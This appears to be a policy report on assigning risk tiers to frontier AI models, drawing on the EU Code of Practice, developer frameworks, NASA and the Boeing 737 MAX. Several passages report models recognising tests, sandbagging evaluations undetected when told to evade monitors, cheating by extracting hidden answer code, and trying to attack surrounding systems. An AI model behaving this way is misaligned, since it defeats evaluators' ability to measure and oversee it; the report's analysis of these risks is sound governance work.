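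Setting a tier in advance is hard partly because a small improvement on each step of a long task can greatly raise the chance of completing it. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and fails if any step fails. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts, compared with about 8% at 95% per step and about 60% at 99%. Testers who count only completed attacks would see almost no successes and then what looks like a sudden new ability, even though the model's skill at each step had risen steadily. Scoring the steps separately would give them earlier warning, provided they knew which steps mattered.

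More recent forecasts have been cruder and have held up fairly well. After testing GPT-5, METR judged that further incremental development of similar models was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves out of human control. It later tested one such successor, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and estimated its "50% time horizon" at 2 hours 42 minutes (range 75 to 350 minutes), which was on trend. This is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. The forecast covered only incremental successors, so before relying on it METR had to check that OpenAI hadn't changed the model's architecture, training incentives or access to tools in a way that mattered for risk.

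Anthropic made a similar forecast in early 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons but had improved on related tests, and Anthropic expected future models to be near the threshold or past it soon. Its next top model was close enough that Anthropic could not tell whether it had crossed the threshold.

Neither forecast gave a score or a date. They gave a company enough reason to prepare, but were too imprecise for a regulator to decide which of two tiers a particular model belonged in. Attempts to be more precise produce very wide ranges, such as MIRI's forecast of 2-fold to 200-fold progress in efficiency over a year.

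### Why tests can understate what a model can do

Tests of the finished model should resolve more uncertainty about its capabilities than forecasts do, but they can fail in several ways, most of which make the model look weaker than it is.

One cause is weak elicitation. If a model completes a hacking task in 10% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, it will succeed at least once in 12 attempts about 72% of the time. An attacker can usually try again, so a tester who allows only one attempt will underestimate what an attacker could do with the model. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers' published accounts of their testing with the elicitation methods in the EU's Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported methods such as repeated attempts, extra tools and longer reasoning. The institute found no mention of any of the methods for models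 from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. Those companies may have used them without saying so, but an outsider can't tell whether a low score is due to limited capability or weak elicitation.

Models can also recognise that they are being tested. Forkast, a trade news site, reports that Apollo Research found signs of this in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily underperform on it, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when told to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI says that Astra otherwise breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. Testers can make tests harder to recognise. On one set of realistic coding tasks, four models from 2025 did little better than chance at telling the tests from real use.

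The third problem is that models become too capable for the tests. When METR (2026) measured GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measurement depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
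|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the tests' reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model wasn't far beyond its rivals and couldn't fully automate AI research, but it had to rely on a forecast from the long-term trend and on other scores shared by OpenAI, the model's developer.

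METR also warned that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. In simulations that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra never did. OpenAI may have trained a better-behaved model, or Astra may have learned to avoid detection. Six days after release, OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to say that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh the results alongside the findings on test awareness.

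### Provisional tiers

A regulator could place a model in the higher tier until someone shows that it doesn't belong there, since people will notice a tier that is too high but may miss one that is too low. This would be a provisional tier, assigned as a precaution while the evidence needed to settle the matter is missing. Two developers have used provisional tiers, though mainly to decide on safeguards.

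#### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), the protections for models at its lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic hadn't determined that the model had reached that threshold. According to its report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Opus 4 did clearly better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on some of the relevant tests, including tasks about acquiring viruses. Some outside testers also reported that its behavior was qualitatively different from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore couldn't rule out that the model needed the protections.

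After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic decided to apply ASL-3 protections to its next top model whether or not it had found them necessary by then, partly to practise applying them. It could also rule out ASL-4, so it knew that Opus 4 belonged in either ASL-2 or ASL-3, and it chose the higher tier.

Anthropic explained that as models approach a threshold, it takes longer to determine whether they have crossed it. It was still evaluating Opus 4 at release and said it might return to the lower level of protection if the model turned out not to need more. In the meantime, the new filters affected customers by adding to the computing needed for each answer and sometimes blocking legitimate requests.

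A commenter on the forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had, and whether the difference meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier promise. The distinction hardly matters for safeguards if the company applies all of them either way. But it would matter a great deal for external assessment, because if a law required assessment tasks only for models that had "reached" a tier, a developer could avoid those tasks indefinitely by leaving a model in provisional status.

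#### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had begun planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cyberattacks, according to Briefly's *Future OpenAI models likely to pose "high" cybersecurity risk, it says*. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High. The level above, Critical, includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

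On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company couldn't rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests and some expert assessments. It restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened the protection of the model's weights, monitored all its work as an agent, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the stricter rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would also slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place.

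Deeper testing followed. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, so OpenAI could not tell how much further its ability went. The company also worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did far better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined the browser flaws into an attack that took control of the host computer when someone opened a file.

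On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared that Astra met the Critical threshold. The tier had been provisional for 25 days, and the tests that settled it were much more demanding than a standard benchmark. OpenAI released the model on 3 September but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers. It acknowledged that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and that the safeguards would at first interrupt some legitimate work.

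Both companies were right to add protections before settling whether the higher tier applied. The provisional tier did less to define the work of outside assessors. OpenAI promised on 7 August to work with government agencies and "select AI safety organizations", but did not specify their tasks or how much time they would have. To work like an integrity level, a provisional tier would have to require all the external tasks listed for the higher tier. This would also give the developer a reason to help settle the question, since it could move to a lower tier only after a deep assessment.

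The drawback is the amount of work. Developers often can't rule out that a new model has entered the next tier. If every model started at the top, assessors could no longer use the tiers to decide where to spend their time, and the few hundred specialists in the field could not assess all the models.

### Screening first

The alternative is to give every model a light test and assess deeply only those that do well on it. The EU's Code has the most developed version of this approach. Under Measure 1.1, a signatory must choose "trigger points" at which it will run lighter tests, and justify its choice. Measure 1.2 lists example ways to define them, including by time, training compute, stage of development, number of users, computation during use, and what the model has access to. If the results warrant it, the signatory must broaden or deepen the assessment, or carry out the full process, which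 the Code requires before release in any case.

The European Commission leaves the trigger points to each company. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that METR doesn't put forward as its own recommendation, suggests a concrete set. The developer would run light tests:

- at each doubling of effective compute
- after each phase of post-training
- before giving more teams access to the model, or giving the model new tools
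- before using the model to run significant internal operations
- when the model shows new abilities on benchmarks.

If algorithms stayed the same, a training run that grew from 10^24 to 10^26 operations would pass six doublings, so the developer would test the model six times before pre-training finished. The triggers about tools and internal operations cover the harm a model can do before its release, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A test in the week before launch would come too late to prevent such harm.

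Setting a tier depends on screening, but the lighter tests used for it don't have to meet the Code's standards for elicitation, so they are the most likely to understate a model's abilities. The same problem affects the Code's exemption from external evaluation for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on light benchmarks, apart from minor differences that don't add to the risk. If both models scored 100%, the new one would meet this condition even if it could find unknown flaws in a browser and the earlier one couldn't. The Code partly guards against this by requiring that the benchmarks be state of the art and that the company have no other reason to think the risk has grown. But these safeguards depend on someone at the company noticing that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between the models.

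### Safety margins and forecasts

A regulator could also move a model up a tier before its score reaches the threshold. The safety margin in the EU's Code must allow for weak elicitation, improvements after the assessment, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. Suppose deeper tests have typically found that a model can handle tasks twice as long as the first round of testing suggested. A tier for models that can do eight-hour hacking tasks should then start at four hours as measured in the first round. Some models whose true limit is five hours will also get the deep assessment as a result.

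Margins work for errors whose size testers can estimate from experience, but they don't help much when testers disagree about what to count. If a tier had begun at 50 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have fallen below it under METR's standard method, even at the top of the 95% interval. Under either of the other two methods, its estimate would have been above 50 hours. The interval covers chance variation in the results but not the choice between methods.

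Forecasts can help with scheduling. Measure 1.1 requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have reached, as a range of dates or a set of probabilities, and to explain their assumptions. They must also tell the AI Office roughly how they plan to develop each model over the next six months and how its successors may differ. If a company expects to reach its next biological tier in the spring, evaluators could reserve virologists and a secure test site in the winter. Reserving them early costs little, but the forecast doesn't oblige anyone to do it. A company that wants to avoid attention also has some reason to forecast a late date.

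Companies can settle the boundaries between tiers completely in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers it critical that the Code makes them do so, because they then can't adjust their tolerance for risk when a release is near. A company may still misjudge which side of a boundary a model is on.

### Correcting the tier after release

Some mistakes will go unnoticed until the model is released and users try things no tester thought of. At a July 2026 meeting, the AI Office and the Code's signatories discussed how information about real-world use could complement pre-release tests, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

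The European Commission's Code sets some deadlines for reassessing models. If a company deliberately changes a released model enough to undermine its safety case, it must finish a full reassessment before releasing the change. Companies must also update the report on each of their most capable models every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, counts as similarly safe, or will have a stronger successor within a month. If a company skipped testing a model because it resembled another one, and that other model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find a new comparison or do the testing.

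Six months is a long time to leave a dangerous model in the wrong tier. Reclassification also can't undo harm, and it does nothing about copies of a model whose weights are public. But it is the only one of these methods that can catch an ability every earlier test missed.

### Testing the first condition

The first of the seven conditions for a workable tier is that someone can assign it from facts available before the assessment. The existing schemes differ greatly in how well they meet this condition.

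| Tier | Can someone assign it beforehand? | What the early facts leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Yes, from the training plan | What the data and post-training will teach the model |
| EU systemic-risk designation | Yes, if the planned compute exceeds the threshold; otherwise the Commission needs other evidence | Which risks the model poses, and how serious they are |
| US state revenue threshold | Yes, from the previous year's accounts | Almost everything about the model |
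| Developers' capability thresholds, and the tiers that companies write under the Code | Only provisionally | Whether the model has the ability that defines the tier |

Little is known early about how dangerous a model is, because the most revealing facts arrive late. No scheme therefore meets both the first condition, that a tier be set beforehand, and the second, that it track how bad a failure would be. But if the first condition means that the tier must be *right* beforehand, IEEE 1012 doesn't meet it in practice either. Software teams start with a level they can defend and correct it as they learn. A capability tier could meet this looser version of the condition if a regulator added a rule for setting the initial tier.

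One such rule would place each new model in the highest tier its developer's earlier models had reached for the same risk. The model would move up as soon as a screen could no longer rule out the next tier, and would move down only after the deeper assessment. Astra would have started at High and moved to Critical on 7 August. Opus 4 would have started one level below the one it was released under, then moved up when its test results came in. A developer's first model could start in the tier of other companies' models with similar general test scores.

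This rule keeps most models out of the top tier without letting a developer choose a low tier for convenience, but it depends on the screen detecting when a model should move to a higher tier.

### What screening saves and what it misses

In a hypothetical set of 100 new models, 10 are dangerous enough to belong in a higher tier. A screen costs $0.3 million per model. It catches 7 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 harmless ones. A deep assessment costs $1 million and makes no errors. These numbers are assumptions, though the prices are close to the lowest estimates for AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits.

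| | Assess every model deeply | Screen first |
|---|---|---|
| Screens | None | 100 × $0.3 million = $30 million |
| Deep assessments | 100 × $1 million = $100 million | 25 × $1 million = $25 million |
| Total cost | $100 million | $55 million |
| Dangerous models missed | 0 | 3 |

Screening saves $45 million but misses three dangerous models, so it is worthwhile only if a miss costs society less than $15 million on average. That threshold is low for this kind of harm. The state laws count an incident as catastrophic if it does more than $1 billion in damage, and a 1.5% chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $15 million.

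The main reason to screen models is to direct a small workforce of assessors, who are scarcer than money. Suppose they can complete only 25 deep assessments a year. If they chose the 25 models at random, they would find 2.5 of the 10 dangerous ones on average, while a screen would lead them to 7. This argument holds only if the screen takes little of the assessors' time. If money were the only limit, the regulator should probably skip the screen and assess every model deeply.

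The example does not specify why the screen misses three models. If the misses are independent, the regulator could run a second screen of the same quality on the 75 models that passed the first. This would catch about two of the three, but the extra screens and false alarms would raise the total cost to about $94 million, nearly as much as assessing every model in depth. If the misses share a cause, for example because the models recognise both tests, the second screen would cost almost as much and catch none of them.

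A shared cause can also make the screen fail for many models at once. The screen might catch all ten dangerous models in seven years out of ten and miss all ten in the other three. The average is still three misses a year, so the $15 million figure is still correct if ten misses do ten times the harm of one. They could easily do more, because hospitals and software firms can help one another recover from one attack but may not cope with ten. The screen might also mainly miss the most capable models, which are probably the best at recognising a test, so the average miss would do more harm.

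Random checks offer some protection. The regulator could pick 10 of the models that passed at random and assess them deeply for another $10 million. In a year with the usual three misses, the check would have about a 35% chance of finding at least one. In a year when the screen missed all ten, the chance would be about 75%, and the regulator would then know to stop relying on that screen and reassess the models it had cleared.

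## Who assigns the tier

A regulator can require each new model to start in its predecessors' tier and move up when a screen can no longer rule out the next tier, but someone still has to interpret the screen's results. A developer that interprets them itself is choosing how much scrutiny it will face and pay for. The fifth condition for a workable tier is therefore that someone besides the developer agrees to it.

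The temptation to choose a lower tier comes more from avoiding delay than from saving on the assessors' fee. An AAL-1 audit may cost $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million, a difference of $400,000. But if the higher tier also adds 20 business days of testing before release, and the model would earn $2 million a day, the delay of 28 calendar days costs $56 million. This can influence even honest staff at the developer, because they know which reading of an ambiguous test their colleagues are hoping for.

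Assessors may have the opposite interest. A firm that sells deep assessments earns more when models are assigned to high tiers, so its opinion on the tier needs checking too.

### Independent authorities and NASA

IEEE recommends, but does not require, that an independent authority agree to a project's integrity levels. NASA takes part of the decision away from the project. Its software engineering rules require independent V&V for missions in its top category and for some in the next. A mission's category depends mainly on its cost, its importance and whether it carries people. NASA's chief of safety and mission assurance can also require independent V&V for any other project. Assurance staff must also classify a project's software themselves or agree with the engineers' classification.

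NASA's approach resembles the EU's two routes to designation. In both, a fairly mechanical rule covers the obvious cases and an official can add others. But NASA is often both the customer and the developer, and it wants its own spacecraft to work. A regulator can't count on an AI company to share its interests in the same way.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, false sensor readings indicated that the nose was too high, and software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. Boeing had added MCAS because the plane's larger engines tended to lift the nose in some conditions.

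Aircraft makers classify each possible failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic, and the class determines the safety requirements. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigator, Boeing classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major". Failures in this class should be rare and might reduce the pilots' control or add to their workload. Boeing reasoned that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving, could return the plane to level flight, and would follow the standard runaway-stabilizer procedure if the movement continued.

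Boeing tested this reasoning in a simulator by moving the stabilizer as MCAS would. It didn't simulate the sensor failure that could cause the movement, so the test pilots didn't face the shaking control column or the airspeed and altitude warnings that the failure would also cause. The pilots on the accident flights faced all of these together and didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

Indonesian investigators of the first crash found that the "major" class did not require Boeing to analyse the failure more rigorously (KNKT, *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report*, 2019, quoted by AirInsight). Boeing was still free to do more than the minimum, although Bellamy (2019) says the class "prevented" more analysis. The investigators also concluded that the assumptions about pilots were wrong and inconsistent with the class, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline,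 pilots contributed to tragedy*.

#### How the design changed

Boeing made MCAS much more powerful during development. It raised the limit on each stabilizer movement from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, more than the original safety assessment had specified, according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019). Boeing also extended MCAS from high speeds to low ones.

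The larger limit made Boeing's assumption about pilots' reaction time more important. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so it would move the stabilizer only about 1.1 degrees if a pilot reacted within four seconds, as Boeing assumed, but the full 2.5 degrees if the pilot took more than nine. The four seconds came from flight-test guidance issued by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of aviation authorities, could find no studies to support that guidance (*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

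It isn't entirely clear how far Boeing reassessed the hazard. Boeing told the NTSB that pilots had re-evaluated it in a simulator after a design change in March 2016 and the hazard class had stayed the same. But the Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of any MCAS software version after the one covering only high speeds. Boeing considered high speeds the critical case, so it didn't update the safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. AirlineRatings reports that Boeing never simulated the full 2.5 degrees at low speed or repeated activations. Boeing may have asked pilots to confirm the class without redoing the analysis behind it.

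#### What the regulator knew

The Department of Transportation OIG's *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. Even so, the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

The FAA lets some Boeing employees approve work on its behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA at first kept the approval of MCAS safety documents, then delegated it to these employees. Some of them showed signs of undue pressure. The FAA received only a summary of the hazard assessment, which left out important assumptions and came too late to influence the design.

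The reviewers recommended that manufacturers tell the FAA about any change in a system's function as early as possible, whatever its preliminary hazard class. They wanted the FAA to re-examine every "major" hazard that depends mainly on the crew's response, to check whether it could be catastrophic. They also wanted manufacturers to have safety staff who are independent of the designers, can influence the design, and repeat the analysis after any change that could affect safety.

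#### What the case supports

The record supports a fairly narrow lesson. Boeing based the class on an assumption it hadn't tested under realistic conditions, and then changed the design in a way that made the assumption matter more. The regulator knew too little to insist on a new analysis. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by putting an agent in a low tier, assuming staff would stop any misbehaviour within minutes, and then letting it work faster or overnight.

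An outsider might not have chosen a higher class at the start, since Boeing's assumptions were consistent with the FAA's own guidance. The case also doesn't show that Boeing chose "major" to save money. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but the deception concerned pilot training. The class was also only one of several problems. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and the Indonesian investigators also blamed maintenance and the crew.

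### Who assigns each AI tier

The existing AI schemes give the developer very different amounts of control over its own tier.

| Tier | Who assigns it | Who can overrule that decision |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | The developer, by arithmetic | A regulator that can check training or chip records |
| US state revenue threshold | The developer, from its accounts | A state attorney general, through the courts |
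| EU systemic-risk designation | The provider by notifying, or the Commission by designating | The Commission, which accepts or rejects any rebuttal |
| Tiers written under the EU's Code | The signatory, which also sets the boundaries | The AI Office can challenge the signatory's reasons |
| Developers' capability thresholds | The developer, which also sets the boundaries | Usually nobody outside the company |

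A developer has less room for judgement when the tier depends on arithmetic, but the developer of a mixture-of-experts model can still choose which parameters to count. A regulator could remove most of that freedom by publishing one counting rule.

EU designation comes closest to meeting the fifth condition because the Commission makes the final decision. But designation draws only one dividing line, and signatories still assign the finer tiers that could guide the depth of assessment.

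Developers sometimes choose the higher tier, as they did provisionally for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-6 Astra. These decisions count against the view that companies will always protect their release dates. However, neither decision obliged the company to accept a fixed set of external tests, so they are weak evidence of what developers would do if a higher tier meant weeks of outside scrutiny.

### Clauses that let developers adjust

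OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to reduce its required safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the reduction won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the reduction and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

A reasonable argument for this clause is that strict filters on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model. But OpenAI itself decides whether it has met the conditions, and two companies with similar clauses could each cite the other's release.

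The clause lets OpenAI adjust safeguards but not the tier, so a High model would remain High. If a law tied external assessment to the tier, OpenAI couldn't use the clause to reduce that assessment. Under Meta's 2025 definition, however, a model is Critical only if it "uniquely" enables a catastrophe, so a rival's release could move Meta's model out of the Critical tier even if the model itself hasn't changed.

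Developers can also redraw the whole scheme. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the categories it tracks for severe harm, leaving it to be handled through usage rules and misuse investigations. The company may be right that persuasion didn't fit the framework, but the change ended the tiers for that risk. As a signatory of the EU's Code, OpenAI must still define tiers for harmful manipulation. In its third policy, Anthropic kept capability thresholds but weakened its commitments for when a model crosses one.

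A company needs some freedom to correct a bad threshold. If any relaxed threshold applied only to models whose training began after the change, the company could still make corrections without benefiting from them immediately.

### Ways to game a tier

The table separates hypothetical methods of gaming from the closest documented cases.

| Method | Hypothetical example | Closest documented case |
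|---|---|---|
| Train just below a line | A developer stops at 9.9 × 10^25 operations and lets the model reason for longer instead | No known case of deliberate avoidance; GPT-5 probably fell below 10^26, but OpenAI had commercial reasons |
| Split the training | A developer puts two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each behind one interface | None known |
| Split the company | A startup trains the model, and the rich company that funds it stops just short of control | None known |
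| Define the hazard narrowly | A developer keeps biological data at 49% of the training set to avoid a rule for models trained mainly on such data | Boeing's engineers did not see MCAS as "new or novel", partly because a military tanker already used it |
| Test weakly | Testers allow one attempt at each task when an attacker would make twelve | Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests lacked basic techniques |
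| Choose favourable assumptions | A developer divides its estimate of harm by a thousand because few people would attempt the attack | Boeing allowed for a one-in-a-thousand chance that a plane would be in certain flight conditions |

None of the documented cases proves an attempt to cheat. Cheating is hard to prove because a developer that deliberately tests weakly can produce the same low score as one that is careless.

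In the last Boeing case, one assumption loosened the reliability requirement for MCAS by a factor of 1,000. For some flight conditions, Boeing treated an MCAS failure as "hazardous", which required a probability of no more than one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the safety assessment combined the system's failure probability with a one-in-1,000 chance of the plane being in those conditions, so the system's own failure probability could be as high as one in 10,000. The review said that this wasn't a standard approach, and that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant to help engineers choose test flights.

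Some of these methods are easier to block with a definition than others. A regulator could add up the compute of all the models behind a product, and state laws already count the revenue of companies under common control. Weak testing is harder to block this way, because someone has to examine how the developer ran the tests.

### Checking the assignment

The most direct remedy is for a regulator to assign the tier. A regulator has no release date to meet and can apply the same tier boundaries to every company. But it needs staff who can question a developer's evidence. Boeing's organisation for delegated approvals had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45, including 24 engineers. Even with the 100 staff that the Code's drafting chairs wanted, the AI Office's safety unit would have to deal with many developers.

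A regulator could instead give an outside evaluator a veto over a low tier. The developer and the evaluator would each write down a tier before seeing the other's. If they disagreed, the higher tier would apply until the regulator decided. The regulator could also bar the evaluator from selling the deeper assessment that a high tier requires, so that it would not profit from choosing one.

The evaluator would also need control over the evidence. The Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times during the 737 MAX's recertification. An AI developer could similarly influence a tier by choosing which version of a model the evaluator tests, or by helping the evaluator interpret the model's failures.

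Publishing the reasons for a tier would let other people check the decision. A developer could state the tier, the results that ruled out the next tier, and the assumptions that would change the tier if they were false. It could also report each new tool or longer reasoning limit, even for a model in a low tier, much as the Joint Authorities Technical Review's members recommended for aircraft. Developers will want to redact some of this, but they could still give a regulator the full version and publish a list of what they removed.

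Internal audit is easier to arrange because the auditors work for the company or under contract to it. They report directly to the board, so the managers responsible for a release don't control their findings. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish audits of models, the systems around them, and the company's decision-making. An audit of decision-making could check whether the people assigning a tier saw all the test results, or whether a manager overrode them.

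Gomez and colleagues also warn that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in a fast-moving company led by its founders, and that few people have the expertise to audit a model's capabilities. They add that major models appear about every 110 days, so an annual audit could find a mistake only after the company had released three more models. Internal audit can support an outside check on the tier, but it doesn't meet the fifth condition by itself.

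### Whether outsiders know enough

Developers can object that outsiders don't know enough to classify a frontier model. The developer's staff have watched the model throughout training, know which tests it passed easily, and can tell a real limitation from a software bug. An evaluator who has only a week with the model may put a harmless one in the top tier because its answers sound expert, or miss a danger that the staff already suspect.

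The FAA's experience partly supports this objection. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that delegation is common around the world and doesn't in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays sufficiently involved. But the FAA lacked information partly because Boeing had scattered the description of MCAS across several documents and kept important assumptions in internal ones. The review team believed the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved in certifying MCAS.

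Outsiders can also make a company explain its classification. After the 737 MAX crashes, an advisory board asked Boeing how its hazard assessments for the whole plane fitted with those for individual systems. Boeing explained this in a document, and the board evaluated and accepted the analysis, according to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022).

METR's work at Anthropic provides some evidence from AI that outsiders can classify models well. METR judged it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold for automated research, and Anthropic later declared, on other grounds, that they had. One case can't establish that outsiders usually do this well, but it suggests that access and time can make up for much of what they don't know at the start.

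The developer should propose the tier because it has the most information, and an outside evaluator should have to confirm it. If the developer thinks the evaluator knows too little to agree to a low tier, it could share more evidence or accept the higher tier while the evaluator learns.

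## When an assessment of a base model covers its derivatives

After a developer and an outside evaluator agree on a model's tier, other people will start changing the model. The original is called the base model, and a model made from it is a derivative. Fine-tuning trains the base a little more on chosen examples, and further training does the same with far more data. Merging combines the weights of several models. Distillation trains a new, usually smaller model on the base's outputs. Assessors can't examine every derivative, so a regulator has to decide when the base's assessment is enough to cover one. This decision falls under the sixth condition, that a tier changes when the object changes.

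### Reused software

IEEE addresses a similar problem in an advisory annex on reused software. Engineers who build a component for several products give it an integrity level based on its intended use. A team that later puts the component into a particular product must assign the level again based on its actual use, and the result determines the minimum tasks. A pump maker that reuses a flow-control routine from a garden sprinkler therefore can't rely on the sprinkler maker's tests alone.

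The pump's team can use earlier V&V results, the developer's own tests and the routine's record in service. But IEEE asks for special care if the routine was built for a different function or different users, if nobody knows what the original users needed, or if documents the team needs are missing. A company that fine-tunes a model it has downloaded could easily face all these problems at once.

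IEEE also lists the weakness of each shortcut. For instance, comparing reused software with an earlier system takes little effort, but a problem hidden in the earlier system may go unnoticed in the new one. A team that can't check the software to the right depth may still use it, provided the team understands, documents and tracks the risk.

The car industry has a method for components whose final use is still unknown. ISO 26262, the international standard on the safety of electronics in road vehicles, calls such a component a "safety element out of context". The supplier of a brake sensor, for example, writes down what it assumes about the car, including how dangerous a failure would be, and develops the sensor accordingly. The carmaker later checks those assumptions against the real car. If one is wrong, the companies have to change the sensor or the car, or show that the difference doesn't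 matter.

A base model is also a component without a known context, and its assessors could write down their assumptions in the same way. But while a carmaker has to check the supplier's assumptions before selling the car, someone who downloads a model's weights may have no duty to check anything.

### The EU's one-third rule

In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. Everything the provider later does to the model, or pays someone else to do, belongs to the same lifecycle, whether before or after release. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), an earlier draft would have let a provider's own modifications create a new model, but the final text rules this out.

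A provider therefore can't avoid its duties by renaming an updated model, and must keep assessing systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, and the European Commission applies this deadline to such a model's entire lifecycle. Because the definition is broad, a literal reading extends the 2027 deadline even to a much-improved 2026 version of an early 2025 model.

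Someone other than the provider who modifies a model (a "downstream modifier") becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge, the Commission offers a rule of thumb that the modification must have used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

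Modifiers often don't know, and can't estimate, how much compute went into training the original model. In that case they use a fallback threshold. For a base model with systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission starts to treat models as general-purpose at roughly 10^23.

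A modifier above the threshold takes on the ordinary documentation and copyright duties of a provider, but only for the modification. A modifier based outside the EU also needs a representative there. If the base model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for such models.

For a base model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the threshold for modifications is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. That much compute would cost around $12 million at the prices Heim and Koessler gave in 2024. A fine-tune of 10^22 FLOP would cost about $7,000 and use 0.02% of the original compute. It would have to be almost 1,700 times larger to reach the threshold.

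| Change to the 5 × 10^25 base model | Share of original compute | Result under the rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Its own provider fine-tunes it | Any | Same model, and the provider keeps its duties |
| An outsider fine-tunes it with 10^22 FLOP | 0.02% | The outsider has no duties as a model provider |
| An outsider trains it further with 5 × 10^24 FLOP | 10% | No duties if the outsider knows or can estimate the original compute; full duties if it can't |
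| An outsider trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP | 40% | The outsider becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk |

In the third row, a modifier's duties depend on whether the base developer discloses the original compute. The actual threshold is five times the fallback figure, so a modifier that can't find out the original compute may have to notify the Commission about a change that a competitor who knows it could make without notifying.

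The line is relative because the Commission wants to treat large and small models equally. If the modifier trains all the parameters, they cancel out of the usual estimate (6 × parameters × tokens):

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new tokens ÷ original tokens

So the rule in effect depends on whether the modifier used more than a third as much data as the original developer, regardless of what the data contained. A company could become a provider by adding trillions of words of harmless fiction, while one that added a small collection of virology protocols would not.

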